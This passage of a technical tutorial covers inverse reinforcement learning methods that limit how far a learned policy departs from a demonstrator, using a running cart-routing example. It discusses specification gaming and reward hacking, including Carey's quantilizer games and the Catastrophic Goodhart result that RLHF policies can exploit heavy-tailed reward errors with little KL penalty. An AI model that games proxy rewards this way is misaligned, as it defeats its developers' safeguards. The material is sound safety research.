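Constraint inference automates part of this search. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and predict the probability that a nearly optimal agent would take each path. They then look for the prohibition that rules out paths with the highest total probability while still allowing every path that a demonstrator took.

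Suppose a driver takes route A in 16 runs and C in 4, and the known reward weighs speed and load equally. With β = 1, the model predicts B in about 35% of runs. Prohibiting B makes the 20 recorded runs about 6,400 times more likely, so the method would infer a ban on B. It would infer no ban from the original demonstrator, who takes B in a tenth of runs. The method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so it suits absolute prohibitions, and a single careless run can prevent it from finding one.

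Comparing demonstrators helps to distinguish preferences from constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers both the constraints that all the demonstrators share and each group's own preferences. The candidate constraints are the states that no demonstrator visited. If drivers who favour speed and drivers who favour load both avoid route B, their different preferences are a poor explanation.

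*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that learns from safe demonstrations how a robot moves, then computes nearby paths that would have earned more reward. It treats these paths as evidence of a hidden constraint, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe run to find it. In simulation, the method produced safer behaviour than earlier methods that also learn from a fixed set of recordings. But it assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them without breaking a constraint. If the demonstrator missed an improvement, the method would mistake the oversight for a constraint. Its output is therefore better used as a list of places to inspect than as a finding that those places are dangerous.

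### Choosing what to ask

People have limited patience for questions, so it matters which ones the designer asks. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) divides the features of an environment into free ones the robot may change, locked ones it must not change, and unknown ones. The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until a person says otherwise. It plans with a linear program over occupancy measures, much like LPAL's. The program forbids any visit to a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

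In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, and others involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot needs to ask about a feature only if its best policy would change that feature under some set of answers. This is true of the carpet, two boxes and one door, but not of a third box and another door, which no optimal policy would change. The algorithm finds the relevant features without planning for every combination of answers, and here it skips 11 of the 16 subsets of those four features.

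If the robot can ask about only k features, it picks the set with the smallest *maximum regret*. This is the value it would lose, under the least favourable answers, by asking about that set instead of the best other set of k features. The researchers ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm matched exhaustive search wherever they compared the two, and it beat a faster greedy method by the most when there were many relevant features and few questions, such as ten features and four questions.

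Sometimes the robot has no safe policy to begin with. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives an example with two paths. Both require changing one shared feature, which has a 50% chance of being free to change, and each also requires changing a feature of its own, which has a 60% chance. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both paths. Starting with one of the other features, which are more likely to be free, takes 2.24.

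Side-effect queries can reveal a harm that the reward omits, such as a dirty carpet, but only if the state description records it, because the method takes the features as given.

The wording of a question matters too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. A feature may vary because the demonstrator doesn't care about it, or because they care but were paying attention to something else. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

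They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. All the participants knew the four objectives, which included keeping a mug upright and staying away from a laptop. The researchers scored the learned reward from 0 to 1. Naming the neglected feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, even though the participants knew the objectives, and showing them the robot's current behaviour beforehand lowered it by 0.016. These effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

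A successor, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two robot movements. The method keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features and starts afresh on the neglected ones, so the robot's questions concentrate on those. In simulation, it beat standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. A language model labels some features as irrelevant to the task, and the method pushes their weights towards zero. If a harm is wrongly labelled irrelevant, the method makes the omission worse.

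Both methods need a list of candidate features. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) produces one through a structured conversation between a stakeholder and a facilitator, who identify people's objectives, decide which are measurable and write those as code. Language models play both roles, so the conversation may bring up ordinary concerns that a designer forgot but is unlikely to reveal something known only to people at the site. If a conversation with real people reveals a harm that the sensors can't measure, the designer should still record it as a reason to stay close to the demonstrator where that harm could occur.

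### Adding features and recomputing the gain

A teacher who knows the true weights can use TRGREEDY, an algorithm from Haug and colleagues, to choose which features to add. In each round the teacher gives the learner the available feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner trains again to match the demonstrator. Suppose the cart's true weights on speed, load and the hazard are in the ratio 5 : 1 : 2.4, and the learner lists only speed. The teaching risk is then 0.46. Adding load would lower it to 0.43 and adding the hazard to 0.18, so TRGREEDY adds the hazard.

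Haug and colleagues averaged results over 100 experiments on 20-by-20 grids, with 70 randomly chosen features available to teach. TRGREEDY did significantly better than adding features at random. An alternative that simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it took far longer and required knowing how the learner learns. Few designers know the true weights, but a specialist who can rank the candidate harms by importance can follow the same principle.

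If the designer recomputes v* with a harm on route B listed as an ordinary feature, v* becomes zero even if the harm is imaginary, so it is more useful to know how large the harm could be. Suppose the site manager establishes that route C is harmless and that the average harm on B is at most h per run. The designer can list speed and load twice each, once as they are and once with h subtracted on route B. Weighted averages of these four features cover every harm between 0 and h.

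| Largest plausible harm on B, h | v* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 or more | 0 |

The smallest hidden penalty that erases the gain, calculated in the first step, is 0.4. The designer therefore needs to use the measurements and questions to check whether the harm on B is below 0.4. If it is, part of the guaranteed gain survives.

### Harms that leave no trace

The recordings can reveal a hidden harm only if the demonstrator noticed it and gave up something to avoid it. Merker and colleagues' model of demonstrations makes the first condition exact. The probability of a path is proportional to

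exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is the path's total of feature i, θᵢ is the true weight on that feature and βᵢ is the attention the demonstrator pays to it. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ drops out of the formula, and the recordings are equally likely whatever its value. A driver who never thinks about noise drives in the same way whether the noise is harmless or unbearable to the people nearby.

A demonstrator may also avoid a harm without doing worse on the listed features. If the cart's demonstrator always takes route C, for example, v* is zero. The demonstrator may have chosen C for its load or to avoid a hazard on B, and the hidden-penalty calculation returns zero in both cases.

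Demonstrations contain no evidence of a harm that never arose while they were recorded, even if the demonstrator was careful. If all the recordings come from dry days, they can't show that route B is dangerous when wet, and measurements on other dry days won't show it either. Checks based on variation can even mislead, because a feature can look as if the demonstrator controlled it carefully when it stayed constant only because conditions never changed. The best chance of finding such a harm is to ask someone who has seen the site in other conditions.

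The apprentice can also create a new harm. Carts may leave plenty of room for people on foot when one run in ten uses route B, but block their way when half the runs do. Nobody at the site has seen that happen, so the recordings and the people who work there may not reveal it.

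## Limiting how far the policy may depart from the demonstrator

No check can rule out a harm that left no trace in the recordings. A designer who still wants some of the guaranteed gain can limit how far the apprentice's behaviour moves from the demonstrator's. The four main ways to do this each require the designer to know something different.

| Option | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees |
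|---|---|---|
| Cap on visits | A multiple C | Omitted harm is at most C times the demonstrator's |
| Limit on average distance | A distance and a ceiling on the harm per visit | Omitted harm rises by at most the distance times the ceiling |
| Probabilities over rewards | A list of possible rewards and how likely each is | The best average result in the worst few per cent of the listed cases |
| Pull towards a prior cost | A guess at the cost of every state and action | A gain that shrinks with the squared error of the guess |

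### A cap on visits

The cap requires, for some number C of at least 1, that

x(s,a) ≤ C · x_E(s,a) for every state and action,

where x and x_E are the apprentice's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. With C = 2, the apprentice may do anything up to twice as often as the demonstrator, but nothing that the demonstrator never did. Syed and colleagues set no such limit, and they point out that the apprentice can behave very differently from the demonstrator. The derivation here adds the cap to their linear program, LPAL, and takes the idea from Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* (2016).

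The proof is short. Let h(s,a) be any omitted harm that is never negative. Multiply both sides of the cap by h(s,a) and add up over all states and actions:

Σ h(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ C · Σ h(s,a) x_E(s,a).

The apprentice therefore causes at most C times as much omitted harm as the demonstrator. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is, where it occurs or how large it is.

LPAL treats x_E as fixed, so the cap adds one linear constraint for each state-action pair. Copying the demonstrator always satisfies the cap, so the guaranteed gain still can't be negative.

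For the cart with three routes, the cap C limits routes B and C to a share of 0.1C each, which leaves route A a share x_A of at least 1 − 0.2C. The two leads average 0.16 − 0.2x_A, so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.04(C − 1). The apprentice reaches that gain by using routes B and C as much as the cap allows. At C = 5 it stops using route A, and raising the cap further changes nothing. The last column below assumes that each run on route B causes an average harm of 10.

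| C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Guaranteed gain | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.04 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.08 | −1.92 |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | −3.84 |

If each run on route B causes harm H, the true change is (C − 1)(0.04 − 0.1H), which is zero at H = 0.4 for any C. The cap therefore reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, and can't turn a harmful departure into a useful one.

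To show that a departure is an improvement, the designer also needs an upper bound k on the demonstrator's own omitted harm. Departing then raises that harm by at most (C − 1)k, so the true gain is at least the capped gain g minus (C − 1)k. The designer can let the solver choose C by maximising g − k(C − 1), which is still a linear program. For the cart, the best choice is C = 5 if k is below 0.04 per run and C = 1 if k is above 0.04.

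Accident records can supply such a ceiling only if accidents are fairly mild. If the demonstrator has had no accidents in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If an accident causes a harm of 10, this gives k = 0.03, which is just low enough to justify the departure. If it causes a harm of 10,000, k is 30, which is far too high.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by expected utility, then picks at random from the top share q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the guarantee that picking from the top 10% causes on average at most 10 times as much harm as picking from the whole distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. This multiple, 1/q, is the C in the cap.

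If the cart's designer weighs speed and load equally, a quantilizer with q = ½ keeps the better half of the demonstrator's runs. Out of 100 runs, these are the 10 on B, the 10 on C and 30 of the 80 on A. Doubling these shares gives 20%, 20% and 60%, the same as capped LPAL at C = 2. But a quantilizer needs a known utility, while LPAL finds the worst-case weights as part of the solution. In a problem with many steps, LPAL also can't simply sort the visits and keep the best, because its flow constraints require the apprentice to travel to each state it visits.

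Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when this is the best available strategy. Carey assumes that the demonstrator's average unlisted effect is no worse than −k. If unlisted harms are unlimited but unlisted benefits are limited, some quantilizer has a worst-case guarantee at least as good as any other strategy's. A strategy that gives any probability to an action the demonstrator never takes can lose without limit.

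The conclusion changes with the assumptions. If the harm has a known limit but the benefits don't, Carey proves that the best guarantee comes from either copying the demonstrator or optimising fully, rather than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only an exact copy has a guarantee. For example, suppose each run on route B does an unlisted harm of a million, and each run on route C brings an unlisted benefit of a million. The demonstrator uses the routes equally, so the effects cancel. An apprentice that takes B in 11% of runs and C in 9% stays within a cap of 1.1 but loses 20,000 per run on average.

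Carey also tested quantilizers in three games by training them to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In the first, a simulated one-legged robot is meant to hop forwards, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forwards. In the second, a car is meant to climb a hill to a finishing line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, the player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

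The quantilizers did better than full optimisation, which gamed the proxy in all three games. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. The amount of data was probably one difficulty, since the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 runs for the hopping task but only about 4 for pinball.

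### Where the cap fails

The proof uses the demonstrator's true occupancy measure, but the designer has only an estimate. Suppose the demonstrator takes route B in 10% of runs and the designer records 20 runs. There is a 12% chance that none of them uses B, in which case the cap forbids it. There is also a 13% chance that four or more use it, which makes the estimate at least 20%. With C = 2, an estimate of 20% allows the apprentice to take B in 40% of runs, four times the true rate.

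The errors are worst for rare events. If the demonstrator enters a dangerous area once in 10,000 runs, and 100 recorded runs include one such entry, the estimate is 1%. A cap of twice the estimate then lets the apprentice enter at up to 200 times the demonstrator's true rate. The designer can guard against this by using a low estimate of x_E, such as the bottom of a confidence interval. That gives up some of the gain, and if the estimates are too low the program has no solution, because the apprentice's visits must still add up to 1/(1 − γ). Grouping similar states makes the estimates more reliable, but the guarantee then covers only harms that are equally severe throughout each group.

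A harm can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the cart damages the floor of route B only when it goes that way twice in a row. If the demonstrator chooses routes independently, 1% of consecutive pairs are both on B. At C = 5 this becomes 25%, so the damage rises 25-fold rather than fivefold. MIRI reports a related finding by Taylor that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Adding the previous route to the state restores the guarantee, but the designer has to know that the order of the runs matters.

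If the state omits something that the demonstrator can see, even C = 1 gives no protection. Suppose route B is dangerous when wet, one day in five is wet, and the demonstrator takes B only on dry days. The recordings don't include the weather, so they show only that the demonstrator took B in 10% of runs. An apprentice that matches that rate regardless of the weather will take B on wet days in 2% of all runs, which the demonstrator never did.

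The cap also limits harm only relative to the demonstrator's. If a driver already does an average harm of 1 per run by using route B, an apprentice with C = 5 may do 5. Setting C = 1 only preserves the harm. A cap is therefore a poor choice when the demonstrator's record is unacceptable, or when the harm takes so long to appear that nobody knows that record.

### Limits on average distance

A designer could instead limit how much behaviour changes overall, as measured by *total variation*. This is the proportion of visits that the apprentice moves from one place to another, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the demonstrator's and the apprentice's shares of visits. If it is at most d, the average harm per step rises by at most d times the largest harm of any visit, much as in Geiger and Straehle's bound for imitators.

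For the cart, a total variation of d gives a guaranteed gain of 0.2d, up to the full 0.16 at d = 0.8. A limit of 0.05 allows a guaranteed gain of 0.01, but it also allows the apprentice to take a route the demonstrator never used on 5% of runs. If that route carries a harm of 10,000, the average loss is 500 per run. Any limit above zero leaves the loss unbounded if the harm is unbounded.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is a more common measure of distance:

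KL = Σ x(s,a) log[x(s,a)/x_E(s,a)],

with both occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. It is infinite if the apprentice does anything that the demonstrator never did, so it rules out new actions, as the cap does. But it barely registers a large increase in something very rare. Raising the chance of an event from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006, although any harm from that event rises a thousandfold.

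Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how serious this can be when a quantity is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily large average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. They construct it by raising the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This increases the average by at least roughly c, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

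Suppose, for example, that the harm in one of the demonstrator's runs exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. The average harm is then 2, and the construction with c = 10 gives the following.

| Threshold t | Demonstrator's chance of exceeding it | Apprentice's chance | KL divergence | Apprentice's average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 22 |
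| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 22 |

The average harm rises elevenfold in every row, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. A cap of C = 2 would rule out all three changes, because the apprentice exceeds the threshold at least 1,000 times as often as the demonstrator.

Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on a learned reward and add a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. If the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed and true utility isn't, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than it. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably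 fails in practice.

Kwa and colleagues also scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable under the language model that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. So the construction doesn't seem to work on these reward models, but they warn that future ones may have heavier tails.

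One proposed remedy is to bound the reward. LPAL's listed features are already bounded, so its apprentice has no incentive to seek out extreme errors in them. But these bounds don't limit the true harm, because an apprentice may enter a catastrophic state for a small gain in the listed features, and the KL penalty for doing so may be very low.

*Correlated Proxies* gives a better alternative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squares of the ratios x/x_E:

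χ² = Σ x_E(s,a) [x(s,a)/x_E(s,a)]² − 1.

In each row of the table above, χ² is about 100, while KL shrinks toward zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average harm rises by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the harm under the demonstrator. At C = 2, the cart's χ² is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.3H, so the bound is 0.15H, compared with an actual rise of 0.1H. The bound holds even if harm has no maximum, but it requires a finite standard deviation, which the heavy-tailed example doesn't have.

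The penalty's effect also depends on which distributions it compares. Many methods compare action probabilities in each state, where small changes can add up over many steps. A driver with a 1% chance at each step of leaving the road for good has a 63% chance of being off it after 100 steps. In two of the environments in *Correlated Proxies*, simulations of glucose monitoring and pandemic mitigation, training with penalties on action probabilities never improved on the starting policy's true reward. Training without any penalty led to reward hacking in every environment in the paper.

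The paper's theory suggests a penalty of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the starting policy. With r = 0.8, the penalty is 0.6σ. To know r, the designer needs some measurements of the true reward, including any harm the features omit.

A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), reformulates the problem as a max-min problem. It counts visits directly if states and actions are discrete, and otherwise trains a classifier to estimate the ratio x/x_E. A designer could use the same estimates to enforce a cap on visits in a large problem. But a cap depends on the largest ratio, and the estimates are least reliable where the demonstrator rarely goes.

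### A distribution over rewards

Syed and Schapire's algorithm guards against the worst-case reward in its class, however implausible. A designer who can judge which rewards are more likely may prefer to weight them by probability.

*Inverse reward design* gets these probabilities from the reward that the designer wrote. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that, in the environment where the designer developed it, the written reward leads to behaviour that is nearly optimal under the true reward. The written reward is therefore evidence of what the designer wanted in that environment, but provides little evidence about situations that never arose there.

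*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates this with a robot in "Lavaland", a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The designer wants the robot to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but writes a reward that doesn't account for lava because the training grid contains none. Many possible true rewards fit that choice equally well, and they assign different values to lava. When the robot meets lava in a new grid, a risk-averse planner allows for the possibility that lava is bad and steers the robot around it.

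In two of the four test conditions, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In the other two it had no such feature, but it could still avoid lava by reasoning from its raw observations. The method can therefore protect against a harm that nobody listed as a feature, but only if the harmful terrain looks different to the robot from safe terrain such as dirt.

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) object that such caution can go too far. For example, a vacuuming robot shouldn't refuse to cross red flooring merely because it might be lava. Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose how much weight to give bad possibilities. It starts with a sample of possible reward functions, usually drawn according to their probabilities given the demonstrations.

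BROIL measures risk by the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst share τ of cases, such as the worst 5%. The policy maximises

λ × (average result) + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

At λ = 1 it ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the *baseline-regret* form, the result under each reward is the apprentice's gain over the demonstrator. If reward rᵢ has probability pᵢ, BROIL solves a linear program over the occupancy measure x, a threshold σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each reward:

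maximise λ Σ pᵢ Gᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − (1/τ) Σ pᵢ zᵢ], subject to

- Gᵢ = Σ rᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) − (the demonstrator's value under rᵢ)
- zᵢ ≥ σ − Gᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every reward
- the same flow constraints as in LPAL.

Suppose the cart's designer thinks the true reward is equally likely to depend entirely on speed or entirely on load. Separately, they see a 5% chance of a hazard that does an average harm of 10 per run on route B. With τ = 5%, the baseline-regret form behaves as follows.

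| Chance given to the hazard | λ | Policy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | C always | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0 | The demonstrator's mixture | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | Half B, half C | 0.08 |
| Hazard not on the list | 0 | Half B, half C | 0.16 |

If the designer gives the hazard a 5% probability, the cautious policy copies the demonstrator exactly. At 0.1%, the hazard makes up only a fiftieth of the worst 5% of cases, and the policy is the same as if the designer had omitted it. In both of those cases, the apprentice loses 3.84 per run if the hazard is real. The cautious policy therefore protects against a hazard only if the designer lists it and gives it a high enough probability.

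Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine with four stages of wear. Replacing its parts has a fairly predictable cost, while leaving them alone is cheap on average but sometimes very expensive. They drew 2,000 possible cost functions and looked at the worst 1%. The policy never replaced the parts at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little average return for a much better result in the worst cases.

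The comparison of BROIL with LPAL used a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs. In the single demonstration, the demonstrator crossed only white squares and covered only part of the grid. LPAL also avoided red, but matching the demonstrator's feature totals as exactly as it could made its movements highly random, and it sometimes took a long time to reach the exit. BROIL's baseline-regret form avoided red when set to be cautious and took a shortcut through it otherwise. It beat LPAL on average and in the worst 5% of cases.

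The scores favour BROIL because they came from the probability distribution it optimises. Every reward in that distribution depended only on red and white squares, so a hidden danger on some of the white squares would have affected neither the policies nor the scores. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

The original BROIL needs a finite problem with known transitions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to continuous problems with unknown dynamics. The method scores each batch of runs under every candidate reward, finds the candidates under which the policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on those. This takes more computation but no additional runs. It did much better than other imitation methods when the reward was ambiguous because there were few demonstrations,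 although it too accounts only for the rewards it samples.

### A pull towards a prior cost

Junca and Leiva start from a single guess ĉ at the cost of every state-action pair. They look for a cost function c that stays near the guess and makes the demonstrator nearly optimal, by minimising

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the demonstrator's excess cost under c).

The apprentice is an optimal policy for the resulting cost. α sets how much the guess counts relative to the demonstrations. Costs can take any value between −1 and 1 for each pair, so the designer doesn't have to list features. Without the guess, this class is closed under negation and doesn't guarantee any gain over the demonstrator.

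It is easier to compare this method with the others after solving for c. As long as the limits on costs don't bind, the best c differs from ĉ in proportion to the difference between the apprentice's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. Substituting it back shows that the apprentice maximises

(gain over the demonstrator under ĉ) − ‖x − x_E‖²/(4α),

where the occupancy measures add up to 1. A pull towards a prior cost therefore amounts to trusting the prior while paying a penalty for moving away from the demonstrator. A small α keeps the apprentice close to the demonstrator, and a large one lets it follow the guess.

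In the cart example, suppose the guess ĉ weighs speed and load equally and includes no hazard. At α = 1, the apprentice takes A in about 53% of runs and B and C in about 23% each. At α = 3, it no longer takes A and splits its runs evenly between B and C. The same calculation guarantees that, under any cost c, the apprentice's gain is at least the maximised value minus α‖c − ĉ‖². At α = 1 the maximised value is 0.027, so with a hazard of H on route B the guaranteed gain is 0.027 − H², which is positive only if H is below about 0.16. As with the other distance penalties, the possible loss is unbounded if H is unbounded.

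Junca and Leiva tested the method on a shop that holds up to 15 units of a product. The true costs were 3 per unit ordered and 0.5 per unit held, and the selling price was 15. The demonstrator acted as if the ordering and holding costs were 5 and 8, and so kept too little stock. With a guess of 4, 2 and 14 for the three values, the apprentice matched the optimal policy except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The recovered values were 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The recovered holding cost was further from the truth than the guess, but the policy was still close to optimal.

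In another test, they used the true cost as the guess and varied α from 0 to 0.5. The apprentice beat the poor demonstrator throughout, and its performance hardly changed with α. The learned costs became more accurate as α rose, but this test doesn't show that the guess was responsible for the better policy. When they gave the method an optimal demonstrator and a wrong guess, the error in the learned costs grew with the error in the guess.

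They also compared their broad class of costs with a mixture of three known components, setting α to zero for both. The mixture converged faster. The two gave similar policies in small problems, but the broad class did better in larger ones, perhaps because it adapts more easily to random errors in the algorithm.

A grid experiment is more relevant to omitted harms. The guess marked a random half of the obstacles as costly and set the rest to zero. A moderate α made the learned costs more accurate, but a high α could erase the costs of obstacles that were missing from the guess and seldom covered by the demonstrations. Setting an unlisted harm's cost to zero in the guess amounts to assuming the harm doesn't exist, and a higher α gives that assumption more weight. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α.

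Giving each state-action pair its own cost removes the need for features only if the states record what matters. If wet and dry runs on route B are recorded as the same state, neither the guess nor the demonstrations can give them different costs.

A designer can combine these methods, since LPAL and BROIL both solve for the occupancy measure and can include the same cap on visits. When the cart's designer assigns the hazard a probability of only 0.1%, BROIL alone takes route B in half of all runs. With a cap of C = 2, it takes B in at most 20% of runs. If the hazard is real, the cap reduces the average loss from 3.84 to 0.96 per run.
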